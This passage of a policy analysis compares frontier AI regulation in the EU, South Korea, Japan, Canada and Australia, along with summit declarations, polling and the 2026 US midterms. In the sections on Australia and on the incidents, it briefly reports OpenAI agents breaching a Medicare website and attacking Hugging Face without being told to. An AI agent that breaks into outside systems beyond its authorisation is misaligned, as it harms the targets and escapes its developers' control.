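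The Commission president's speech fits the view that events drive policy better than the AI Act does. The EU passed its frontier rules, and set the date when enforcement would start, more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents changed what the president said and what the AI Office asked companies, but the legal powers were already scheduled.

The Commission's main new effort is to seek a global agreement on AI. It renewed this push after the US midterms, hoping that Trump's defeat had weakened his opposition, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. This resembles Burnham's plan, but the EU already has binding duties at home to offer as a model.

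MEPs have mostly pressed for the existing law to be used. In November Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined campaign groups and researchers in an open letter to the leaders of national governments. The letter backs a Canadian proposal for an international AI body and calls for the frontier rules to be enforced in full, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. It also calls for enough staff and equipment to verify what developers say about their computing power and test results, since the strictest duties now depend on companies' own declarations.

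Comparing the two MEPs with the 70 or so British parliamentarians who asked for a ban on superintelligence is unfair to the EU. Its legislators have already passed the kind of law that British campaigners are still waiting for, and outside groups initiated the letter.

SaferAI was one of the groups that urged the Commission before August to use its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". The sixth month ends in early February 2027.

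## Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and joint international commitments

Of these four countries, only South Korea has binding safety duties in force for frontier developers. Japan's AI law has no penalties. Canada's AI bill lapsed in 2025 and the government has not replaced it. In November 2026, Australia promised binding rules, but it had not introduced a bill by early December. All four governments have signed the same international declarations on AI safety, so signing them is weak evidence of what a government will do at home.

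### South Korea's binding duties and small fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's law. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act also covers foreign companies whose activities affect Korean users.

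The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a company for neglecting the safety duties only if the company disobeys an order to correct the violation. The ministry said it would wait at least a year after the law took effect before fining anyone. Such a fine would hardly affect a frontier company, though the company might not want to defy a public order from a government whose market it values.

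The vote came 19 months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the event-driven view can't explain it. But much of the Act promotes the AI industry through support for research, data centres and start-ups, so legislators could have voted for it as industrial policy. The tiny fines and the grace period are therefore better evidence for the weak-commitment view than the near-unanimous vote is for the broad-support view.

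### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act requires companies to cooperate with government AI policy but sets no penalty for those that don't. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give companies guidance. The Act has no compute threshold and no separate duties for frontier developers.

It also set up an AI strategy headquarters, which the prime minister leads and which includes every cabinet minister. In December 2025 the Cabinet adopted a plan under the Act, with the stated aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The growth-first view describes this policy well.

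Defenders of the law can point out that Japanese companies often follow non-binding official guidance, and that criminal and copyright law still apply to AI. The point about guidance is weaker for frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and have less reason to fear a Japanese ministry's disapproval.

### Canada's caution at home and ambition abroad

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. The Act would have required "high-impact" AI systems to meet safety and human-rights standards, with criminal provisions against reckless use, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). The bill was still in committee in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill. Parliament never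 voted the Act down, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, did not revive it.

Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, in May 2025. Solomon soon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. In a July 2026 interview with Nichols (2026), *Q&A*, he was still making the case for Canadians to adopt AI. His tone changed that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, reported that Solomon said there were "real concerns" about AI but pointed to the government's privacy legislation as the remedy.

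The main new body under that legislation would be a Digital Safety Commission, which would oversee privacy in the private sector and enforce a proposed social media law. Solomon called it "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines", according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. The proposed maximum is $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue. If the larger figure applies, only a company with more than $33 billion in revenue could be fined $1 billion. The commission's remit matters more than the size of its fines. A commission for privacy and social media could punish a chatbot company for mishandling children's data, but would have no obvious power over a company whose unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon.

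Solomon has been more ambitious internationally. On 22 September he said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would test models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He called concerns about frontier models slipping out of control real but not new, and said that safe AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation". Carney had suggested modelling the board on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. That body can't compel its members to act, so an AI version with the same powers could warn governments about a dangerous model but not stop its release.

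When a reporter asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon talked about domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots. He also mentioned a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Global News, *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*). The investment is better evidence of commitment than the board, since Canada can spend the money without anyone else's agreement. But it funds research and doesn't require developers to do anything.

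On 10 November Solomon again expressed concern about the frontier of AI. He named the government's top priority as "Canadian safety and the safety of our kids, ourselves, our privacy, and our data" (Jäger 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). Apart from the general word "safety", his planned laws already cover these subjects.

Canada's House of Commons ethics committee has looked at AI more broadly, holding hearings since late 2025 on the challenges it poses and how to regulate it. In February 2026 the committee heard from Solomon, academics and non-profit groups, and members asked what future rules would look like, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. The topic is broad enough to include superintelligence, but holding hearings does not commit MPs to anything.

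Fear of Washington may explain some of Canada's caution, as it reportedly did Britain's in early 2025. It explains less by autumn 2026, because Canada had pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August and relations were already bad. A simpler explanation is that Solomon's job is mainly to spread the use of AI, and an international board would let him respond to public alarm without making Canada's rules for business stricter than its neighbours'.

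### Australia's two changes of course

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. In December 2025, when Husic was no longer in the Cabinet, the Labor government shelved them in its National AI Plan, as business had wanted, according to *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025). The plan also ruled out a separate AI law and relied on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection (MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*).

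Australia's plan set up an AI Safety Institute and listed artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, among "emerging threats". The Australian Government said in *Keep Australians safe* that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. Ministers kept the option of legislating but for the time being offered companies voluntary guidance.

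The second change began before the public knew of any incident in Australia. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* calls this a decisive shift from voluntary guidance to mandatory regulation. But the firmest requirements were for data centres, which would have to put as much power into the grid as they used and meet rules on water, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). These requirements did not include testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

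In late September Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI had told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address, Global News reports. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such incidents, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). Both had a reason to be agreeable, because they were waiting for Australia to approve large data centres whose computing power they had agreed to buy.

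Two days later Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, explained why the government no longer trusted voluntary codes. He said they are often too weak once companies are under competitive pressure. He also said that detailed rules go out of date as models change. He suggested that the government set a standard for a company's safety process and leave the company responsible for finding, testing and managing its own risks, much as workplace safety law does. The Russian-language article *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026) summarises the speech. His approach answers one common objection to regulating a fast-moving technology, but it works only if the regulator has enough expertise to recognise a poor process.

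On 10 November Albanese said that AI companies would have to follow "mandatory" safeguards to operate in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier companies: keeping their models secure, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation, publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents rapidly and adapting to new standards. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The government has not said which companies the rules would cover, how quickly they would have to report incidents, how large the penalties would be or when the duties would begin.

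The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review of the Medicare breach. One asks agencies only to consider changes to criminal law, possibly including a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would address a gap that the summer's attacks exposed, since nobody at the developer had told the agents to break in.

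The parliamentary inquiry has recommended stricter oversight than the government has announced. Parliament set it up in August, before the breach became public, with members from both main parties. In October it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In its final report, covered on 24 November in Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the inquiry said these experts should have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. Companies that train their models elsewhere could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). That option matters because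 Australia can't inspect an overseas laboratory without the company's consent, though it can make access a condition of doing business in Australia.

The inquiry also recommends barring regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it must disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company based on other evidence. Companies would have less reason to hide an incident, but an offender might escape punishment if regulators couldn't prove the case without its report.

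Australia is the clearest case for the view that events drive support for regulation. Ministers shelved binding rules in December 2025 and promised them again eleven months later, citing a breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor. But the July speech and the August inquiry show that they were already moving towards regulation, and the breach mainly turned their attention from data centres to models. The bill will be a better test of the government's support for regulation than the promise, because Labor has already dropped one set of mandatory rules after business objected.

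### The four policies compared

| Country | Main measure by early December 2026 | Does it bind frontier developers? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Only to cooperate with the government | None |
| Canada | No AI law; proposed laws on privacy and social media | No | None for frontier safety |
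| Australia | National AI Plan; binding standards announced | Not yet | Not yet set |

### What governments signed at the AI summits

Governments have issued a joint text at each of the four AI summits since 2023. The number of signatories has grown, but the texts now include less about severe risk.

| Summit | Who signed | What the text says about severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
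| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China, at ministerial level | Governments should help identify when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; not the US or Britain | No mention of catastrophic harm |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | Concentrates on access, growth and trustworthy AI |

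CSIS describes the same shift in the meetings' focus, from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption. The Paris summit statement praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety, but it singled out the risk to the integrity of information.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Refusals are therefore as hard to interpret as signatures, because a government may think a text does too much or too little.

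Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea all signed declarations at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, but their domestic policies differ. Australia shelved its guardrails two years after endorsing the warning about catastrophic harm, which is the best reason to treat a declaration as weak evidence of support for regulation. A declaration has no legal force and creates no budget, and diplomats choose words that governments with opposing policies can all accept. A new government can also ignore what the last one signed, as the Trump administration has done with the declarations the Biden administration signed at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

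Declarations can still influence later laws. In Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and 20 eventually signed up, according to CSIS. That made it harder for the companies to call the requirement unworkable when California, New York and Illinois later wrote it into law.

### What a ratified treaty would add

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By the end of 2025, 16 countries and the EU had signed it, but none had ratified it. The signatories included the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not Australia or South Korea. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe.

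A government that signs a treaty indicates that it intends to join, and it should not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. When it ratifies the treaty, usually after its legislature has agreed, it accepts the treaty's duties as binding under international law. Later governments inherit those duties unless they formally withdraw. This treaty would also require members to report to one another on how they carry it out. Ratification would therefore be much better evidence of support than another declaration, because it takes effort to obtain and is awkward to reverse.

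Even so, ratifying this treaty would do little to regulate frontier AI. It is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies, and exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use. No international court enforces it. A treaty on severe risk would have to require governments to impose specific duties on developers, such as reporting incidents or letting outsiders test unreleased models, and each country would still need domestic law to enforce them. In November 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for an international convention to set global AI rules, as well as a domestic law and a new regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

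American opposition is the largest obstacle to such a treaty. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Trump repeated this in his speech to the General Assembly a year later, even though the summer's attacks had given him a reason to reconsider. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a UN security briefing that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", Global News reports, but the United States did not change its position.

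The United States signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, even though the head of its delegation said that Washington rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration was voluntary. The United States might also support the Canadian board and Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact if they were voluntary, but American companies could then ignore them, which they couldn't do with national laws. If Australia passes the rules it has announced, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to accept independent evaluation to operate there, whether or not the United States signs an international agreement.

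## Whether voters and AI incidents move governments

Polls in the United States and Britain find large majorities in favor of stricter control of advanced AI. The American majorities existed before AI agents attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, so a swing in public opinion probably doesn't explain why several governments changed course that autumn. The incidents may instead have drawn more attention to the issue. Industry warnings and an American election may also account for some of the change attributed to the incidents.

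### What people tell pollsters

In late September, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which conducted the poll, selects its panel at random rather than accepting volunteers. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, the aim Trump most often cites against regulation.

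*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 65 percent of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. This question measures support for regulation more directly than asking whether AI is moving too fast, because someone who thinks it is may still not want a law. But some respondents may have had rules on deepfakes in mind, rather than rules on the risks of advanced AI.

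Campaign groups ask more directly about the most capable systems. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent of Americans surveyed wanted companies either to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable before building it, or never to build it at all. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a YouGov poll in Britain, where 82 percent supported compulsory testing by the government's AI institute, 71 percent a licensing regime and 60 percent a ban on AI that becomes smarter than humans. ControlAI's summary doesn't give the question wording, so readers can't tell what alternatives respondents had.

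The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed people arguments for and against each proposal, after experts from both sides had reviewed them. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation, while 77 to 84 percent found the arguments in favour convincing. After seeing both, 79 percent backed a compulsory government test, compared with 81 percent in March 2024 (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This is the best evidence that public support holds up when people hear opposing arguments, but the proposed test was for AI that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire or treat. It would look for bias and security flaws, but it would not check whether AI could help with biological weapons.

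| Poll | Who answered | Dates | Question or proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 2,140 US adults, random panel | 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | 29 September–5 October 2025 | Superhuman AI only once proven safe, or never | 64% |
| Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 US adults, volunteer panels | 30 July–7 August 2025 | Government test for decision-making AI | 79% |
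| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 UK adults | 16–17 January 2025 | Compulsory testing of advanced models | 82% |

Competition with China complicates these results. In December 2025, a Fox News poll made registered voters choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). When pollsters don't force the choice, many people want both. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and more wanted to slow it down. Politicians who put growth first can therefore cite public opinion too.

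### One poll, eight sizes of majority

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much depends on the question. The institute, whose report makes a case for binding rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways:

| Question | For more oversight | Other option, or opposed |
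|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities? | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch? | 68% | 20% |
| Required review or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies? | 62% | 24% |
| Support mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Support a formal review process before release? | 65% | 19% |
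| Support federal national-security testing? | 59% | 23% |

The standards in the first question would stop AI from being used to make biological weapons or from evading human control. The alternative was to leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users, which few people would choose and few politicians propose. The fourth question is closer to the real dispute in Washington, because the White House offers voluntary review. Respondents still favor oversight by almost three to one on that question, but nearly three times as many people choose the alternative as in the first.

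Support depends as much on the proposal as on the alternative. National-security testing had the least support of the eight proposals, partly because only 56 percent of Democrats backed it. The American AI Security Act would give this testing to an intelligence agency.

Support for a ban changes even more with the alternative offered. The institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Sixty-three percent preferred this to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred it to mandatory standards. The Future of Life Institute also found 64 percent support for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. In the same survey, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37 percent supported both. Both campaigners for a pause and their opponents can accurately cite these polls, because most Americans would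 accept a pause but would prefer another policy.

The highest figure in the AI Policy Institute's report, 86 percent support for a "guaranteed off switch", comes from asking people whether they agreed with a statement. They did not have to consider who would control the switch or what would happen to a hospital that relied on the system. The figure shows that very few voters object to the idea of a kill switch, but it doesn't measure how many would still support the AI Kill Switch Act after hearing the case against it.

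The wording of a poll question can change which age group looks most worried. AP-NORC found that 70 percent of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 and older (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, 41 percent of those under 35 were more concerned, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. Differences between the samples may explain part of this, but a young person can also be excited about AI and still want it to slow down.

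In all eight versions, though, most voters chose more oversight. A legislator who votes for compulsory testing is unlikely to be defying public opinion. Whether voters would punish a legislator for voting against it depends on how much the issue matters to them.

### Few voters put AI first

In an NBC News poll in October, only 3 percent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason notes that this is still a rise, since practically nobody would have named them in 2024. When AP-NORC asked voters, also in October, which issues were among their most important, about eight in ten named the economy or the cost of living, and about two-thirds named healthcare and the war in Iran, according to AP's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*.

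Voters who did care about AI safety also had trouble telling the parties apart. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' averages were close on safety and regulation and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A voter worried about loss of control therefore had to study the individual candidates rather than rely on party.

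This favours the weak-commitment view, because a member of Congress risks little by ignoring a popular issue if few voters rank it first and the other party is no better on it.

### What the exit poll measured

On election day, 23 percent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent a "major" factor. Some commentators read the combined 56 percent as a mandate for AI regulation. These figures are consistent with the 3 percent in October, because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important.

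The sources differ on what the voters were judging. Crowell & Moring describe the subject as "AI and data centers", and Reason as "AI data centers". Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. If the question mentioned only data centres, the 56 percent is not direct evidence of voters' views on rules for AI models.

A survey of 1,000 adults in August asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI or the AI industry, and 10 percent the cost of utilities. According to *Reason*, electricity prices are the main worry. That doesn't fit this survey well, though people who complain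 about energy or water may also be thinking of their bills. Severe risk from AI was a minor reason in both accounts.

The dispute over electricity also began well before the incidents of 2026. In November 2025, Georgia's Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities after a campaign about rising bills and data centres. AP predicted in *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) that the subject would matter in the midterms.

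Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres reflects wider fears about AI. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent would ban local data centres if the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would if the data centre's AI systems had to follow safety standards. The option with safety standards also included job protections, so the 19-point drop could reflect fear of unemployment. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs and of rising energy prices. He wants stricter AI rules, yet he did not mention AI escaping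 human control.

Local ballot measures show the same thing more clearly. Voters decided 41 of them, including 21 in Ohio, and restrictions on data centres won in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Reason reports two defeats. The measures included bans, moratoriums and limits on energy use. These results are strong evidence that voters will act against data centres, but weak evidence that they will act on the risks of advanced AI. A literal response to these voters would be legislation on electricity bills, and the Senate took up roughly that six days after the election.

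### Races in which AI was contested

Democrats won almost everywhere in November, so a win by a Democrat who campaigned on AI says little about AI by itself.

Michigan's Senate race came closest to a vote on severe AI risk. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won, proposes banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and creating an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had also called for slower development by the election, so voters were choosing how far to go as well as whether to act. William Lawrence won a House seat in the same state after calling for a pause on AI development, though he built his campaign on opposition to local data centres.

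Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a House seat in San Francisco. His win shows that a politician can write such a law and still get elected, though San Francisco elects Democrats in any case. Doug Fiefia's Republican primary win in Utah is better evidence, because the White House had opposed his AI bill and he won in June, before the attack on Hugging Face and five months before the Democratic wave. But this was only one state legislative primary, and voters may have liked him for other reasons.

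In Texas, the argument was about data centres. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". Nazzaro and Frazin report that in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but a campaign group then found that it was still issuing some. He lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium. Voters' anger had changed his stated position within about a year, much faster than concern about losing control of AI has changed anyone's vote in Congress.

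It is harder to say whether the issue decided seats. The Conversation's survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers took party loyalty and ideology into account. But most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, and CBS News found that they still voted mainly for Republicans. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests this was because Republicans had already moved to the same side, so Democrats had no contrast to advertise. Or Democrats may have used these advertisements where they expected to struggle.

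Newsweek calculated that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were AI boosters. That means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

### The incidents

Three incidents had the clearest political effects: the breach of Australia's Medicare website in June, the attack on Hugging Face in July and the cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November. At Medicare and Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents did things that nobody at the company had told them to do. In the British attack, people seem to have used AI as a tool, so someone can take it seriously without believing that AI systems will escape human control. By October, AI agents had also breached research institutions and several government agencies, according to Pointer.

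### What politicians did before and after

| Who | Before the incident | After it | What else happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan, US House | Published a draft with binding duties, 4 June | Introduced the FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Two months of work on the draft |
| Lieu, US House | Text of his kill switch bill, 13 July | Introduced it with Moran, 23 July | Little |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz, US Senate | Thune and Klobuchar introduced an AI bill in 2023 | Negotiated a duty of care in September, then stalled | An Anthropic researcher's public resignation; an approaching election |
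| Trump | Ordered a voluntary review process, 2 June | Signed a voluntary accord in September | Company leaders' calls for a slowdown; the same election |
| Newsom, California | Signed a disclosure law, September 2025 | Ordered work on shutdown powers, 18 September; proposed them, 18 November | The same warnings and election |
| European Commission | New powers already due on 2 August | First formal questions in late August; its president called for slower development, 16 September | Company leaders' calls for a slowdown |
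| Albanese, Australia | Announced standards, mainly for data centres, 15 July | Promised binding duties for frontier companies, 10 November | A parliamentary inquiry |
| Burnham, Britain | Rejected a superintelligence ban, September | Promised a cyber security law and sought a global agreement, 30 November | A letter from his AI Security Institute |

The first two rows are the weakest evidence for the view that events drive government action, because both House bills were under way before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Illinois had also enacted its audit law two weeks before that date.

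### Incidents, warnings or an election

Polls show no rise in public concern about AI after July, as would be expected if the incidents had worked by frightening the public. In a poll of 9–11 May, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to YouGov (2026), compared with 64 percent in AP-NORC's late-September poll. The two pollsters used different questions and panels, so this doesn't prove that concern fell, but a large increase would probably have been visible. The Annenberg centre's poll can't show a change after July because its second and final wave ended on 19 July, according to its topline report. A majority was already concerned in May, so politicians who moved in the autumn were not following a new one. They may have noticed the existing majority or changed their own assessment of the danger.

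The breach's effect is easier to isolate in Australia, because the government there learned of it three months late. By then the government had already begun to move away from voluntary guidance, so the breach can explain only the promise of 10 November. It was probably a cause of what Australia now proposes, because one of the duties promised that day, to report incidents rapidly, directly addresses OpenAI's delay.

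The American election cannot explain much of what happened in Canberra or London, and neither Albanese nor Burnham faced a general election that autumn. Electoral motives are harder to rule out in Washington. Democrats demanded an AI vote in September, when doing so could embarrass the Republican leadership. But some legislators kept working on AI after polling day, when Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill on compulsory reviews and Moran helped to launch the AI safety caucus. The exit poll may have encouraged them, in which case the election influenced them by showing what voters thought rather than by making candidates look for a campaign issue.

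Industry warnings are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. People familiar with the Senate talks credited them mainly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and Rogers credited a warning from Anthropic's chief executive. The biggest burst of activity in the United States came in September, after these warnings had begun, rather than in the weeks just after OpenAI's disclosure, though the August recess explains part of that delay.

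But the warnings and the incidents were not independent. The state legislators who called for a pacing agreement on 3 September cited new reports on the Hugging Face attack. An attack also makes a warning harder to dismiss as science fiction. Most plausibly, the incidents persuaded some politicians directly and made many others willing to listen to insiders. The evidence can't separate these two effects, because no government experienced one without the other.

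Trump heard the same warnings and knew of the same attack, yet he offered voluntary measures before and after it. Incidents seem to hasten action by politicians who already lean towards regulation, or who have no firm view, more than they change the minds of those who have decided against it.

The effect also depends on whether a bill is ready to pass. In late October a scandal broke over the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. By 1 December the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. By contrast, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, no frontier safety bill had reached the floor of either chamber. Lawmakers already had several chip bills to draw on and a defence bill to attach them to, and both parties wanted to be tough on China. Supporters of safety rules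 also had bills but hadn't agreed on which one to pass.

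## How industry lobbying and competition with China limit support

Campaigners often blame industry lobbying when governments fail to regulate frontier AI, while opponents of regulation point to competition with China. Lobbying seems to weaken particular legal duties more than it reduces politicians' support for regulation, and AI companies now disagree about what the law should require. Competition with China is a serious argument against pausing American development but a weak one against milder rules, and some politicians cite it as a reason to regulate.

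### Whom British ministers met

British ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings between October 2024 and December 2025, according to lgonza's essay on ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, held 314 of them. Industry participants in the department's AI meetings outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across the whole government.

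Members of a group founded by some ControlAI staff wrote the essay, which recommends giving ControlAI more money, so they have an interest in the result. But the count comes from official disclosures, so readers can check it against records such as DSIT's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings with external organisations*. The essay's figures don't quite add up. If non-industry groups had 28 meetings, a ratio of 8.7 to 1 gives industry about 244, which leaves roughly 40 of the department's 314 meetings unexplained.

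The official records also miss some contacts, because political advisers don't have to publish their meetings with companies. Varun Chandra, an adviser to Keir Starmer, met American technology firms, but confirming this took 12 months of freedom of information requests, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*. Chandra and Microsoft's vice-chair discussed Trump's presidency in two of their meetings.

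Frequent meetings don't prove influence. As lgonza acknowledges, meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and some of the talks may have been about data centres or research funding. Ministers who had already decided to put growth first would also want to meet more companies, so the meetings could be a result of the policy as well as a cause. To show influence, a researcher would have to find a duty that ministers dropped after companies asked them to. Nobody can do that for Britain's delayed frontier AI bill, because the government never published a draft.

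### What lobbying changed in Brussels

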